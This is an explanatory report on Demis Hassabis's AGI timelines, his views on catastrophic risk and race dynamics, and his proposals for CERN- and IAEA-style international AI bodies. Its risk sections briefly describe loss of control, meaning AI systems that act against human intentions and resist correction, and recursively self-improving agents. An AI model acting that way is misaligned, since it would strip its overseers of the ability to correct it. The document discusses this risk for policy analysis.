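# Demis Hassabis on AGI timelines, catastrophic risk and international governance

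## Who Hassabis is and when he expects AGI

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and ran it until August 2026, for most of that time as part of Google. He now chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. His aim from the start has been artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. He expects it within a few years, thinks it could go catastrophically wrong, and wants international bodies to oversee it.

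Hassabis was born in London in 1976. He was a chess prodigy, designed video games in the 1990s, and then became a neuroscientist. His doctoral work showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on, also lose the ability to imagine a rich new scene. That finding comes up in the introduction to a conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published as a transcript. In the conversation, Hassabis recalled pitching DeepMind to British investors with a two-step business plan: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. He said the investors were "quite confused". The founders had a couple of million dollars and took no salary, and for what felt like six months their first game-playing system could not win a single point at Pong.

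Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Reports at the time said the founders had obtained an ethics board to oversee the technology and a promise to keep it out of military use. But by April 2025 Google was selling its services, including DeepMind's AI, to armed forces such as those of the United States and Israel, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

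On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the Gemini models, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), the change came at a bad time for the company, because its next flagship model was months late and several senior researchers had left for rivals. Hassabis told staff in writing that AGI was close and that he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. He made all but the last of the forecasts below while running one of the leading labs.

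In this report, a frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Misuse means harm done by people who use AI for bad ends, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Loss of control means harm done by an AI system that acts against human intentions and that people cannot reliably correct. Hassabis singled out these two dangers in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, which Versolexis transcribed.

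### What he counts as AGI

Hassabis measures AGI against the brain because the brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. He told Stebbings that AGI is "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". By that definition, a model that wrote better code than most programmers would still fall short if it learned nothing from its previous work. 程 (2026) writes in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* that Hassabis regards the industry's race for top scores on fixed tests, such as GPQA (hard science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), as optimisation on narrow tasks.

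In February 2026, by 程's account, Hassabis proposed a test for AGI that people now call the Einstein test. A system trained only on what humanity knew before 1901 would have to work out, without hints, what Albert Einstein published in 1905: special relativity, the explanation of the photoelectric effect, the theory of Brownian motion and the equation E = mc². InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) gives the same dates. In the version given by Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, the training data stop at 1911 and the system has to derive general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915.

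The 1911 and 1901 tests are quite different. A system given the knowledge available in 1911 already has special relativity and Einstein's 1907 insight that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. It still has to find the right mathematics, which took Einstein years, but the direction is set. A system given only the knowledge available in 1901 must first notice that something is wrong with the accepted ideas of space and time. It would also lack some evidence that Einstein had, since his paper on the photoelectric effect draws on measurements that Philipp Lenard published in 1902.

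The cut-off, in either version, is meant to rule out recall. Any current model can recite relativity because it has read the theory in thousands of textbooks, so reciting it doesn't show whether the model could have come up with it. But the test is an awkward definition of AGI. Far less text survives from before 1901 than a modern model trains on, so a model might fail because it had too little data, not because it lacked originality. Nearly every physicist alive in 1905 also failed to come up with relativity. Hassabis is measuring machines against the best that a human mind has done, which is a fair reading of "all the cognitive capabilities" but a much higher bar than matching a competent adult.

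His list of what current systems lack has stayed fairly stable. In April 2025 he said models could not yet "ask truly novel questions" or come up with hypotheses that nobody had thought of (quoted in Market Monitor's *Human-level Artificial Intelligence could arrive within a decade*). In January 2026 he named better memory and continual learning, which he told Kantrowitz (2026) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* "has not been cracked yet".

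Hassabis gave the fullest version to Stebbings in April 2026. Today's models stop learning when their training ends. The brain replays the day's memories, probably during sleep, and works some of them into what it already knows, but nobody has found an equally good way to add new knowledge to a model that took months to train. For memory, models rely on long context windows (the stretch of text a model can take in at once), which he called "a bit brute force". They also plan badly over long periods and are inconsistent, or "jagged". A model can be superb when a user puts a question one way, yet is liable to fail at something elementary when the wording changes slightly.

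All of these were still on his list in 2026. By October, according to InternetUA's account of a *Wall Street Journal* interview, he was stressing two of them, consistent thinking and original ideas. This doesn't mean continual learning had been solved, since a newspaper profile wouldn't necessarily cover every item.

In April, Hassabis put the chance that AGI needs a further breakthrough at about 50/50, and expected any new component to be added to today's large language models rather than replace them. This is consistent with a list of four or five missing abilities only if he thinks more computing power and steady engineering might supply them without a new idea. Someone who thinks each ability needs its own discovery should expect AGI later than he does.

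### His forecasts from 2010 to 2026

Hassabis told Stebbings that when he and his co-founder Shane Legg started DeepMind, they extrapolated from the growth of computing power and the progress of algorithms and estimated that AGI would take about 20 years. "I think we're pretty much on track," he said. He was recalling this sixteen years later, but he added that Legg's blog posts with predictions from the period are still online.

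In May 2023, Hassabis gave a vaguer and more excited estimate, reported in Bove's *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (2023). Two years later, he returned to a longer range, five to 10 years, in the *60 Minutes* interview behind CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. He made several more statements in spring 2026, including one in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that AGI could come in four years or even sooner.

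| Date | What he said | Source | Implied years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 20 years | His recollection in 2026, Versolexis | About 2030 |
| May 2023 | Could be "just a few years" | Bove | 2026 to 2028, if "a few" means three to five |
| April 2025 | Five to 10 years | CBS News | 2030 to 2035 |
| 2025 and January 2026 | About 50% by 2030 | Secondary reports | Even odds by 2030 |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | Transcript, Versolexis | By spring 2031 |
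| May 2026 | Four years, or even sooner | Axios | 2030 or earlier |
| May 2026, published in June | 2030, "plus or minus a year" | Transcript, McDowell | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | *Wall Street Journal* interview, via Kanchwala | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Much of the press coverage in October described a drop in Hassabis's forecast from "three to five years" to "two to three". 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) traces the earlier figure to the Stanford conversation, but the phrase does not occur in the transcript. Hassabis said 2030, give or take a year, which is roughly three to five years from May 2026, so the newspaper figure is probably a conversion. The October figure of two to three years is a paraphrase in Kanchwala's account, which directly quotes only "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer". Kanchwala also notes that other outlets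 quote longer windows from Davos and from a summit in India in February, and calls the exact path of Hassabis's forecasts disputed.

His tone also changed within the year. In January 2026 he thought talk of the singularity was "very premature", according to a summary of a Bloomberg interview in Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). In May he closed Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". At Stanford a few days later he explained that he meant the era around the arrival of AGI, and that people would recognise the foothills when they looked back in ten years. His explanation was milder than the headlines suggested, but it still differed greatly from his view in January.

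In April 2025, Hassabis said AGI was "five to 10 years" away, which meant between April 2030 and April 2035. In October 2026, he said "two to three years", which meant between October 2028 and October 2029. The near end of his range is now a year and a half earlier, and the far end five and a half years earlier. If he had kept to his old dates, his estimate in October 2026 would have been three and a half to eight and a half years.

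If the middle of each range is his best guess, that guess has moved three and a half years earlier, from October 2032 to April 2029. The range has also narrowed from five years to one as his confidence has grown, losing two years on each side. The near end moved less than the far end because the narrowing pushed it later, partly offsetting the shift towards the present.

The middle of a forecaster's range can differ from his best guess, though. If the secondary reports are right that in 2025 Hassabis gave even odds of AGI by 2030, his best guess was already at the near end of "five to 10 years", and the rest of the range allowed for delay. On that reading, his central date has moved by about a year, from 2030 to 2029, and the forecast looks much earlier mostly because he seems to have dropped later dates such as 2033.

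This second reading fits the table better. His 2010 estimate pointed to 2030, and his estimate was still 2030 in May 2026. He hinted at an earlier date in May 2023, but "could be" is a weak claim. The main shift came between May and October 2026, when the centre of his range moved about a year earlier. In an essay published that July, he wrote only "a few short years".

He has given reasons for the growing confidence, though not specifically for the October revision. At Stanford he said that agents, meaning AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks on their own, had become "genuinely useful" that year, and that several things had arrived sooner than he expected. Axios reported growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. 澎湃新闻 also cites progress at Isomorphic Labs as a basis for the new date, but doesn't quote Hassabis making that connection.

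None of this obviously supports a one-year window. A range naturally narrows as an event gets closer, but his has narrowed more than that would explain. Its far end used to be twice as distant as its near end and is now only one and a half times as distant. He also still names unsolved research problems, and it is notoriously hard to predict when a research problem will be solved. At Stanford he criticised some of his peers for being "way too certain". He was talking more about AI's effects on society than about dates, but the criticism applies to dates too.

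### Sooner, later or already here

In 2025 Hassabis expected AGI later than most other heads of AI companies did. TIME called his estimate of five to 10 years "rather pessimistic" by industry standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI within Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it could come as early as 2026. The gap has since nearly closed, mostly because Hassabis shortened his timeline. The early end of his October estimate now falls within Altman's timeframe.

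Amodei's forecast is harder to compare with Hassabis's because it uses a different standard. Kanchwala reports that at Davos in January 2025, Amodei predicted AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years, which means between early 2027 and early 2028. That is a year or two earlier than Hassabis's forecast, but a system could beat almost everyone at almost every task and still fail the Einstein test, since almost everyone would fail it too.

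Others say that AGI has arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared that humanity had entered the AGI era when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. 程 reports the remark in Chinese, so Brockman's English wording may have differed slightly. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast that he thought AGI was here. He then said there was zero chance that thousands of AI agents could build a trillion-dollar Nvidia by themselves.

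Hassabis was looking at much the same models in October and saw two or three more years of work. Because the disagreement is about the present, it concerns the definition of AGI rather than the speed of progress. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and "most" allows for the gaps that Hassabis's "all" rules out. Huang's concession also reflects this difference in definition. People built Nvidia, so by Hassabis's definition a system with no chance of doing so is not yet AGI.

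The strongest recent evidence against Hassabis's view of what AI still lacks comes from mathematics. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). On 6 October the company released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well any efficient method can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026).

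In one respect such results are better evidence than the Einstein test could be. Text from after 1901 could slip into the training data for that test, but no human had the answers to these problems. The origin of the method is disputed in the Navier–Stokes case. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The proofs also make it hard to maintain that AI systems only recombine what they have read. If Moshkovitz is right about the new construction, AI systems can produce an idea nobody had thought of, at least in mathematics, and that ability is half of what Hassabis found missing in April 2025.

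The other half was asking novel questions, and the proofs are little evidence of that ability. Mathematicians had already stated both problems precisely, decades ago in the case of Navier–Stokes, and a computer could check each step of an attempted answer. In 1905 nobody had set Einstein the problem of redefining simultaneity, and no program could check his answer. Hassabis made a similar distinction at Stanford when he talked about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies no human had played. He counted those strategies as novel ideas, but said there were levels of creativity beyond them. The autumn's proofs rank much higher on that scale than AlphaGo's moves, but they fall short of the kind of achievement his test describes.

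Definitions explain less of the gap between Hassabis and people who expect AGI later than he does. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, doubts on technical grounds that the current approach will lead to human-level intelligence at all. According to 程's summary, LeCun thinks that, at best, researchers might show within five years that they are on the right path. Hassabis thinks large language models will be at least a key component of AGI.

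The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May 2026 and reported the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The milestone was AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). Both figures assume that the milestone comes this century, so they leave out whatever chance the panellists gave to its coming later or never.

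The panel and Hassabis both set a high bar. The panel's requires AI to reach the top tenth of every desk profession, so a single profession where AI lags would delay the date. Hassabis's requires every cognitive capability of the human mind, without the jaggedness he complains about. A system that met his bar should be able to do a lawyer's or an accountant's job very well, and it is hard to see why meeting the panel's should take another 18 to 21 years. The difference in wording may explain a few of those years, and the timing of the poll, which closed before the summer's models and the autumn's proofs, may explain a few more. The rest is a disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

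## How he weighs catastrophic risk against scientific benefit

In May 2023 Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people in the field signed, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not sign.

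Signing the statement commits a person to very little. It contains no probability, date or policy, and its organisers wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the worst risks seriously. A signatory can keep building AGI without contradicting it. But he can't easily dismiss the danger afterwards, and he owes people some explanation of why he is building a technology whose risks he has ranked with nuclear war.

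Hassabis is not among the prominent signatories of two texts that called for stronger measures. An open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Bengio signed both. Hassabis also wants rigorous science and a wide public debate before the last steps to AGI, so he differs from the second text mostly on what should happen if those don't come in time.

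### Misuse and loss of control

Hassabis thinks misuse and loss of control are equally important but "operate over different timescales", he said in July 2025 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. Misuse comes first, and his warnings about it have become more specific. He argued in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* in February 2025 that companies would build powerful agents because they are useful, and that the same agents would be more dangerous in the wrong hands. In December 2025, he said in Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* that attacks on energy and water systems were "probably almost already happening now", though perhaps not yet with very sophisticated AI.

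In July 2026, Hassabis described current AI-driven cyber risks as "warning shots" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He said that within 18 months, open-source models could have those cyber capabilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. That period ends in January 2028, nine months before the earliest date in his October forecast for AGI. If he is right about both, the world could face the worst kinds of misuse before it has AGI.

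Hassabis worries about open models because nobody can recall them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can run a copy and try to strip out its safeguards. But he also favours open science, and he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had not heard a clear way to shut out bad actors while letting everyone else build. He said AI might help by giving early warning of biological or nuclear misuse, as long as that AI was itself reliable. This defence may therefore depend on first learning how to control AI.

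He has offered fewer concrete examples of loss of control. In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wrote that people would need robust safeguards to keep control of agents that improve themselves recursively, meaning that each version helps to build a better one. He had included his own lab in this work in January 2026, when he spoke of the "self-improvement loop that we're all working on" during a Davos panel with Amodei that the World Economic Forum transcribed.

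Hassabis's optimism about loss of control depends on a condition that he thinks the world is failing to meet. He told the same panel that technical safety was "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space". In July he repeated that he was confident people could solve it under those conditions, but then wrote: "Currently, as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that."

### Why he won't give a probability

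Hassabis refuses to estimate "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys civilisation, though other AI researchers often do. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* reports that in 2024 he told the podcast Hard Fork that putting a probability on it was "nonsense". He argued there that the disagreement between Hinton and Yann LeCun shows that nobody knows. The next year he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a number would imply precision that isn't there. He said only that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible".

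Disagreement among experts is a good reason to distrust a precise figure like 12%, but a weaker reason to refuse even a rough range. Experts also disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, and Hassabis still forecasts its arrival to within a year or so.

Hassabis says that nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how controllable it will be, and that it could end disease and scarcity or cause a catastrophe. He therefore says the only rational approach is "cautious optimism", which means going ahead while doing perhaps ten times more research on the risks than the field does now. He adds that he would be really worried about humanity's other problems, such as climate change and ageing, if he didn't know something like AI was coming.

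But uncertainty and high stakes alone could justify waiting as much as going ahead, since a civilisation can still build AGI after a delay but not after destroying itself. Choosing between the two requires at least a rough estimate of what would be lost by delaying and how much danger the delay would remove.

Suppose the whole world could delay AGI by ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so if AGI would have prevented every death from its first day, the delay would result in 600 million deaths, equal to 7.5% of the eight billion people now alive. Counting only those eight billion, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. If AGI would have prevented only one death in ten, the threshold drops to 0.75 points. A "non-negligible" risk could be well above or well below either figure.

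Hassabis seems to have weighed the risk against the benefit in some form, and he favoured delay. According to McDowell's transcript, he said at Stanford in May 2026 that if he could have waved a magic wand, scientists would have built AGI in a shared research facility, and it would have arrived perhaps ten years later. His case for building AGI now therefore depends less on the uncertainty than on his belief that no single lab can bring about such a delay.

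### What AlphaFold is evidence for

AlphaFold is the best evidence for his hopes. A protein starts as a string of amino acids and folds into a three-dimensional shape, which does much to determine its function. An average protein could in principle fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways, far too many for a computer to try one by one. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) describes how AlphaFold learned patterns from about 150,000 structures, which biologists had painstakingly worked out over three or four decades, and used them to narrow the search to plausible shapes. It could then predict an unfamiliar protein's structure in seconds, accurately enough for experimental scientists to use.

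Over the following year DeepMind ran AlphaFold on all 200 million proteins known to science and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, put the results in a free database. Hassabis said at Stanford that three million researchers in 190 countries use AlphaFold. For example, he said, scientists working on neglected diseases can now go straight from a protein's predicted structure to looking for drugs. Selling access could have made a great deal of money, but he said giving it away was an easy decision.

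Turning a protein structure into a medicine still takes a lot of work, which Isomorphic Labs, split off from DeepMind in 2021, is trying to do. It raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to 澎湃新闻, and reported that its newer system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of predicting how proteins bind to other molecules. In October it had several candidate drugs for cancer and immune disorders in the studies that precede a trial application. It planned to file its first application and begin its first human trial by the end of 2026. Most drugs that enter trials never reach patients, so it will take years to know whether Isomorphic has sped up the development of cures.

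"There should be 20 AlphaFolds," Hassabis said at Stanford, and he told the AI industry to stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer and actually cure it. At Davos he said the industry was not putting enough of its effort into such work.

He also makes a much larger claim, that AGI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, with a century of change happening in a decade. He sometimes multiplies the two figures and calls the result a hundredfold. The comparison conveys scale, but nobody could check it as a forecast because he doesn't say what he is measuring. He complained at Stanford that economists are sceptical and ask where the effect is in GDP, which seems a reasonable question. The comparison also supports his concerns about risk as well as his hopes for benefit. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the speed would make the change harder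 for society to deal with.

AlphaFold is a narrow system that predicts the structures of molecules. It can't write malicious code, deceive its users or pursue a goal across the internet. It delivered its benefits without AGI, so it is weak evidence for building AGI quickly. Hassabis made much the same point at Stanford. In his magic-wand version of history, the public would have benefited from AI before AGI arrived, because researchers would have turned parts of the general work into more specialised systems like AlphaFold. If that's right, ten years without AGI would have meant losing less than his list of AGI's benefits suggests.

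A decent reply comes from Hassabis's own account of when the AlphaFold method works. He looks for three things in a problem: a vast number of possible answers, enough data (or a simulator) to learn from, and a clear measure of success. Protein folding had all three, thanks to decades of other people's laboratory work. Much of science has no such database or agreed measure of success, and someone must still decide which questions are worth asking. A general system might help there when even a hundred systems like AlphaFold might not. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 support this reply better than AlphaFold does, because they came from systems that weren't designed for a single problem. The proofs show that general systems can bring scientific benefits, but not that those benefits justify building the systems so quickly.

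### The race, and when he would pause

Hassabis blames the hurry on competition between companies and between countries, chiefly the United States and China. The competition between companies is "pretty life or death" for them, he said at Stanford, and may be the most ferocious the technology industry has seen. He had hoped for something closer to a scientific project, but he says the situation changed because language models worked far better than he expected and chatbots turned AI into a product that companies could improve with engineering and money.

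He describes the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Making a model safer takes time, so a lab that skips the work gains an advantage over one that doesn't, and everyone ends up taking less care than they would like.

In January 2026 he said several times that he would welcome a slower pace. In Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, he said that shortages of parts such as memory chips were holding the industry back and that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". On the Davos panel he wanted "a slightly slower pace" than even his own forecast implied. In an exchange reproduced in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing, and he replied, "I think so." He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West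 would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* read these remarks as an admission of helplessness, made in the same week that Canada's prime minister declared a rupture in the international order. The journalist Robert Wright, quoted in New Savanna, was less sympathetic and thought the remarks were easy to make when nobody expected all the other players to agree.

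Taken literally, though, Hassabis's "I think so" doesn't fit a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player does best by defecting whatever the others do, so a lab would race on even if all its rivals had paused. Hassabis says he would stop. His preferences look more like those in an assurance game, where everyone would rather cooperate as long as the others do too, but they don't trust each other to do it. Players in an assurance game need reliable evidence that the others have slowed down. A prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties, and these become necessary if even one important lab or government would exploit a pause.

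Part of his condition came closer to being met in September, when Amodei called for a slowdown and the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Hassabis wrote on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). He was backing a call whose supporters ran American companies, though in January he had called even a Western pause useless. He may have come to see some value in a partial slowdown, since his July essay had already proposed that a new standards body could coordinate one among the frontier labs. By September, however, he was no longer chief executive, so he couldn't slow Google DeepMind down on his own authority.

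### The people who disagree with him

Some critics think anyone who sees a risk of extinction from AI should stop building it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Days later a former Google DeepMind employee warned that AI could "kill all humans" and that time to prevent it might be running out, according to CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026). In October Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs.

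Hassabis had in effect already answered them by arguing that if one company stops, the others carry on and the company that stopped loses its say. He told the Stanford audience that his lab was "only one actor", and that he had spent years building influence over how the technology arrives and intended to use that influence.

The first half of this answer is weaker than it sounds. Google is one of about four leading companies and has enormous resources, so its effort puts pressure on the others. At Davos, minutes before he wished for a slower pace, Hassabis was pleased to have brought back the intensity of a start-up and said Google was "getting used to shipping our models more and more quickly". Leaving the race would not have stopped it, but it would have given the others one less reason to hurry. The second half, about influence, is better because it explains why a careful person might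 stay, provided that the influence changes what the company does.

Hassabis's position is close to that of many of the people who worry most about the AI race, who ask for something short of stopping. In July 2026, staff from across the labs called on Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. They did not yet ask any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause.

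Other critics think the danger is overblown. Donald Trump said in September that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. Hassabis responds by pointing to expert disagreement, as he does against p(doom). When people like Hinton and LeCun can't agree, he argues, nobody is entitled to assume that the risk is zero. That argument establishes that the risk deserves study, but leaves open whether it is large enough to justify slowing anything down.

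A more cynical version is that talk of extinction serves the leading labs, because it makes their products sound powerful and encourages rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. Hassabis partly agrees. At Stanford he said the public may be detecting "ulterior motives" in some of the industry's messages, such as raising money. His own warning about open models also suits Google, which keeps its best models closed. But he told Axios that the labs' future proprietary models would be dangerous too, which he would have less reason to say if he were trying to protect Google. Self-interest also can't explain why Hinton, Bengio and many other academics signed the CAIS statement, since they had no frontier model to sell.

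### Two decisions at Google

If influence is his reason for staying, the fairest test of that reason is what Google did while he ran its AI lab. In 2018 Google published a list of uses of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons. It dropped the list in February 2025. Hassabis defended the change in a company blog post written with James Manyika, another Google executive. They argued that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together, including on national security.

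This was a large step for a man whose company had reportedly joined Google on the promise that its technology would stay out of military use. Five months later he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a Manhattan Project for AI, with states racing to turn it into a weapon, would be "very dangerous" and "not the right use of the technology". The two positions are compatible, since a company can support its country's armed forces and still oppose a crash programme. But a company can refuse to build weapons on its own, and Google gave up that restraint while the geopolitical race was getting worse. Hassabis had given AlphaFold away without waiting for his rivals to do the same. He later argued that a pause is no use unless everyone joins in, but that reasoning would excuse dropping almost any safety promise that puts a company at a disadvantage.

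The other case concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing the model's first safety report, or model card. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking transparency commitments that Google had made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks.

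People were using one of the world's most capable models before outsiders could read what Google had found in its tests. The delay was only three weeks, and the tests themselves may have been done on time. In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis says that something as consequential as AI calls for the scientific method rather than a "hacker mentality of building first and asking questions later". His July 2026 essay lists publishing model cards among the practices that every frontier lab should adopt. Publishing them on time is among the easiest precautions he recommends, and Google did not need its rivals' agreement to do it.

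## His calls for international bodies modelled on CERN and the IAEA

The kind of pause Hassabis would support depends on worldwide agreement. Since 2023 he has described several international bodies that might bring about such an agreement, and his list has changed.

He gave an early version of this proposal to The Guardian in October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to International Business Times' *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he wanted to start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. He also wanted a version of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for AI safety research, and an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

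By early 2025 he was asking for a CERN for AGI, where researchers from many countries would work together on the most advanced systems, and an IAEA-like agency to monitor unsafe projects elsewhere. NDTV's *AI Could Achieve Human-Like Intelligence By 2030 And 'Destroy Mankind', Google Predicts* described a third body he wanted as a UN-like umbrella organisation. He called it a "technical UN", and its members would decide how to use the systems. He no longer included a body modelled on the climate panel.

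The biggest change was from shared safety research to shared development of AGI. A safety laboratory could work alongside the companies and give them its results, but a shared AGI project would have to take over their most valuable work. Hassabis may not have changed his mind, though. In August 2024 he said on Google DeepMind's podcast that he still thought a CERN for AI was the best path for the last few years of an AGI project. At Davos in January 2026, in the exchange that New Savanna reproduced, he said that scientific collaboration near the threshold of AGI "was always my dream". In 2023 he may have asked only for what governments meeting to discuss safety were likely to accept.

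Three months before the Guardian interview, Lewis Ho and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, compared four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The paper presents their views rather than Hassabis's, but it includes rough counterparts to most of the bodies he proposed.

| Ho and colleagues' model | Its job | Obstacles they saw | Hassabis's nearest equivalent |
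|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on opportunities and risks | Thin science, political pressure | IPCC-like panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | Fast-changing technology, states that won't join | IAEA-like monitor |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Widen access to advanced AI | Useful systems can also do harm | Part of the "technical UN" |
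| AI Safety Project | Give safety researchers large computers and advanced models | Drawing researchers away from the labs, companies unwilling to share models | CERN for AI safety |

The CERN-style body that Hassabis now describes is more ambitious than any of the four models, because none of them is a joint effort to build AGI.

### A scientific panel

The IPCC reviews published science rather than doing its own research, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow, with major reports usually five to seven years apart, but a government that has approved the text can't easily dispute it afterwards. An AI panel would use the same process to assess what the technology can do and how dangerous it is.

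AI moves much too fast for that timetable, since a report from six years ago would predate ChatGPT. AI experts also agree on less than climate scientists do. Hassabis said at Stanford that leading AI researchers would "definitely" not agree on a short list of necessary checks, according to McDowell's transcript. A panel could still help by setting out exactly where they disagree.

Agreement on the science doesn't guarantee action either. Hassabis told The Guardian that the world had taken too long to respond to climate change and couldn't afford a similar delay with AI. Much of the delay on climate change came after the IPCC published its first report in 1990.

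Two bodies now do much of this job. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. The UN panel is meant to report every year and doesn't cover military uses. Neither body needs governments to approve its findings line by line. That lets both work faster than the IPCC, but makes them easier for governments to ignore.

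### A shared laboratory

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. Its members pay roughly in proportion to national income and share machines that few of them could afford alone. Its founding convention rules out work for military requirements and obliges it to make its results generally available. In the version Hassabis described at Stanford, the best researchers would criticise each other's ideas, test systems rigorously and make sure they understood each step.

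The comparison with CERN is weakest on money. CERN could not sell the Higgs boson, the particle it found in 2012, but companies can sell a better AI model as soon as they finish it. Chatham House, a British foreign affairs institute, points out that a CERN for AI would need access to companies' models and data. These are what competing companies have most reason to keep secret. The laboratory would also need far more money than CERN. At the start of 2026, Alphabet alone planned to spend more than $170 billion on capital projects that year, roughly a hundred times CERN's annual budget.

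Openness is a harder problem because it conflicts with Hassabis's own worry about published weights. A CERN for AGI would therefore have to keep its main product secret, and probably many of the methods behind it. With tight security, vetted staff and a result of great military value, it would begin to resemble the Manhattan Project that he has called "very dangerous", with international control as the main difference.

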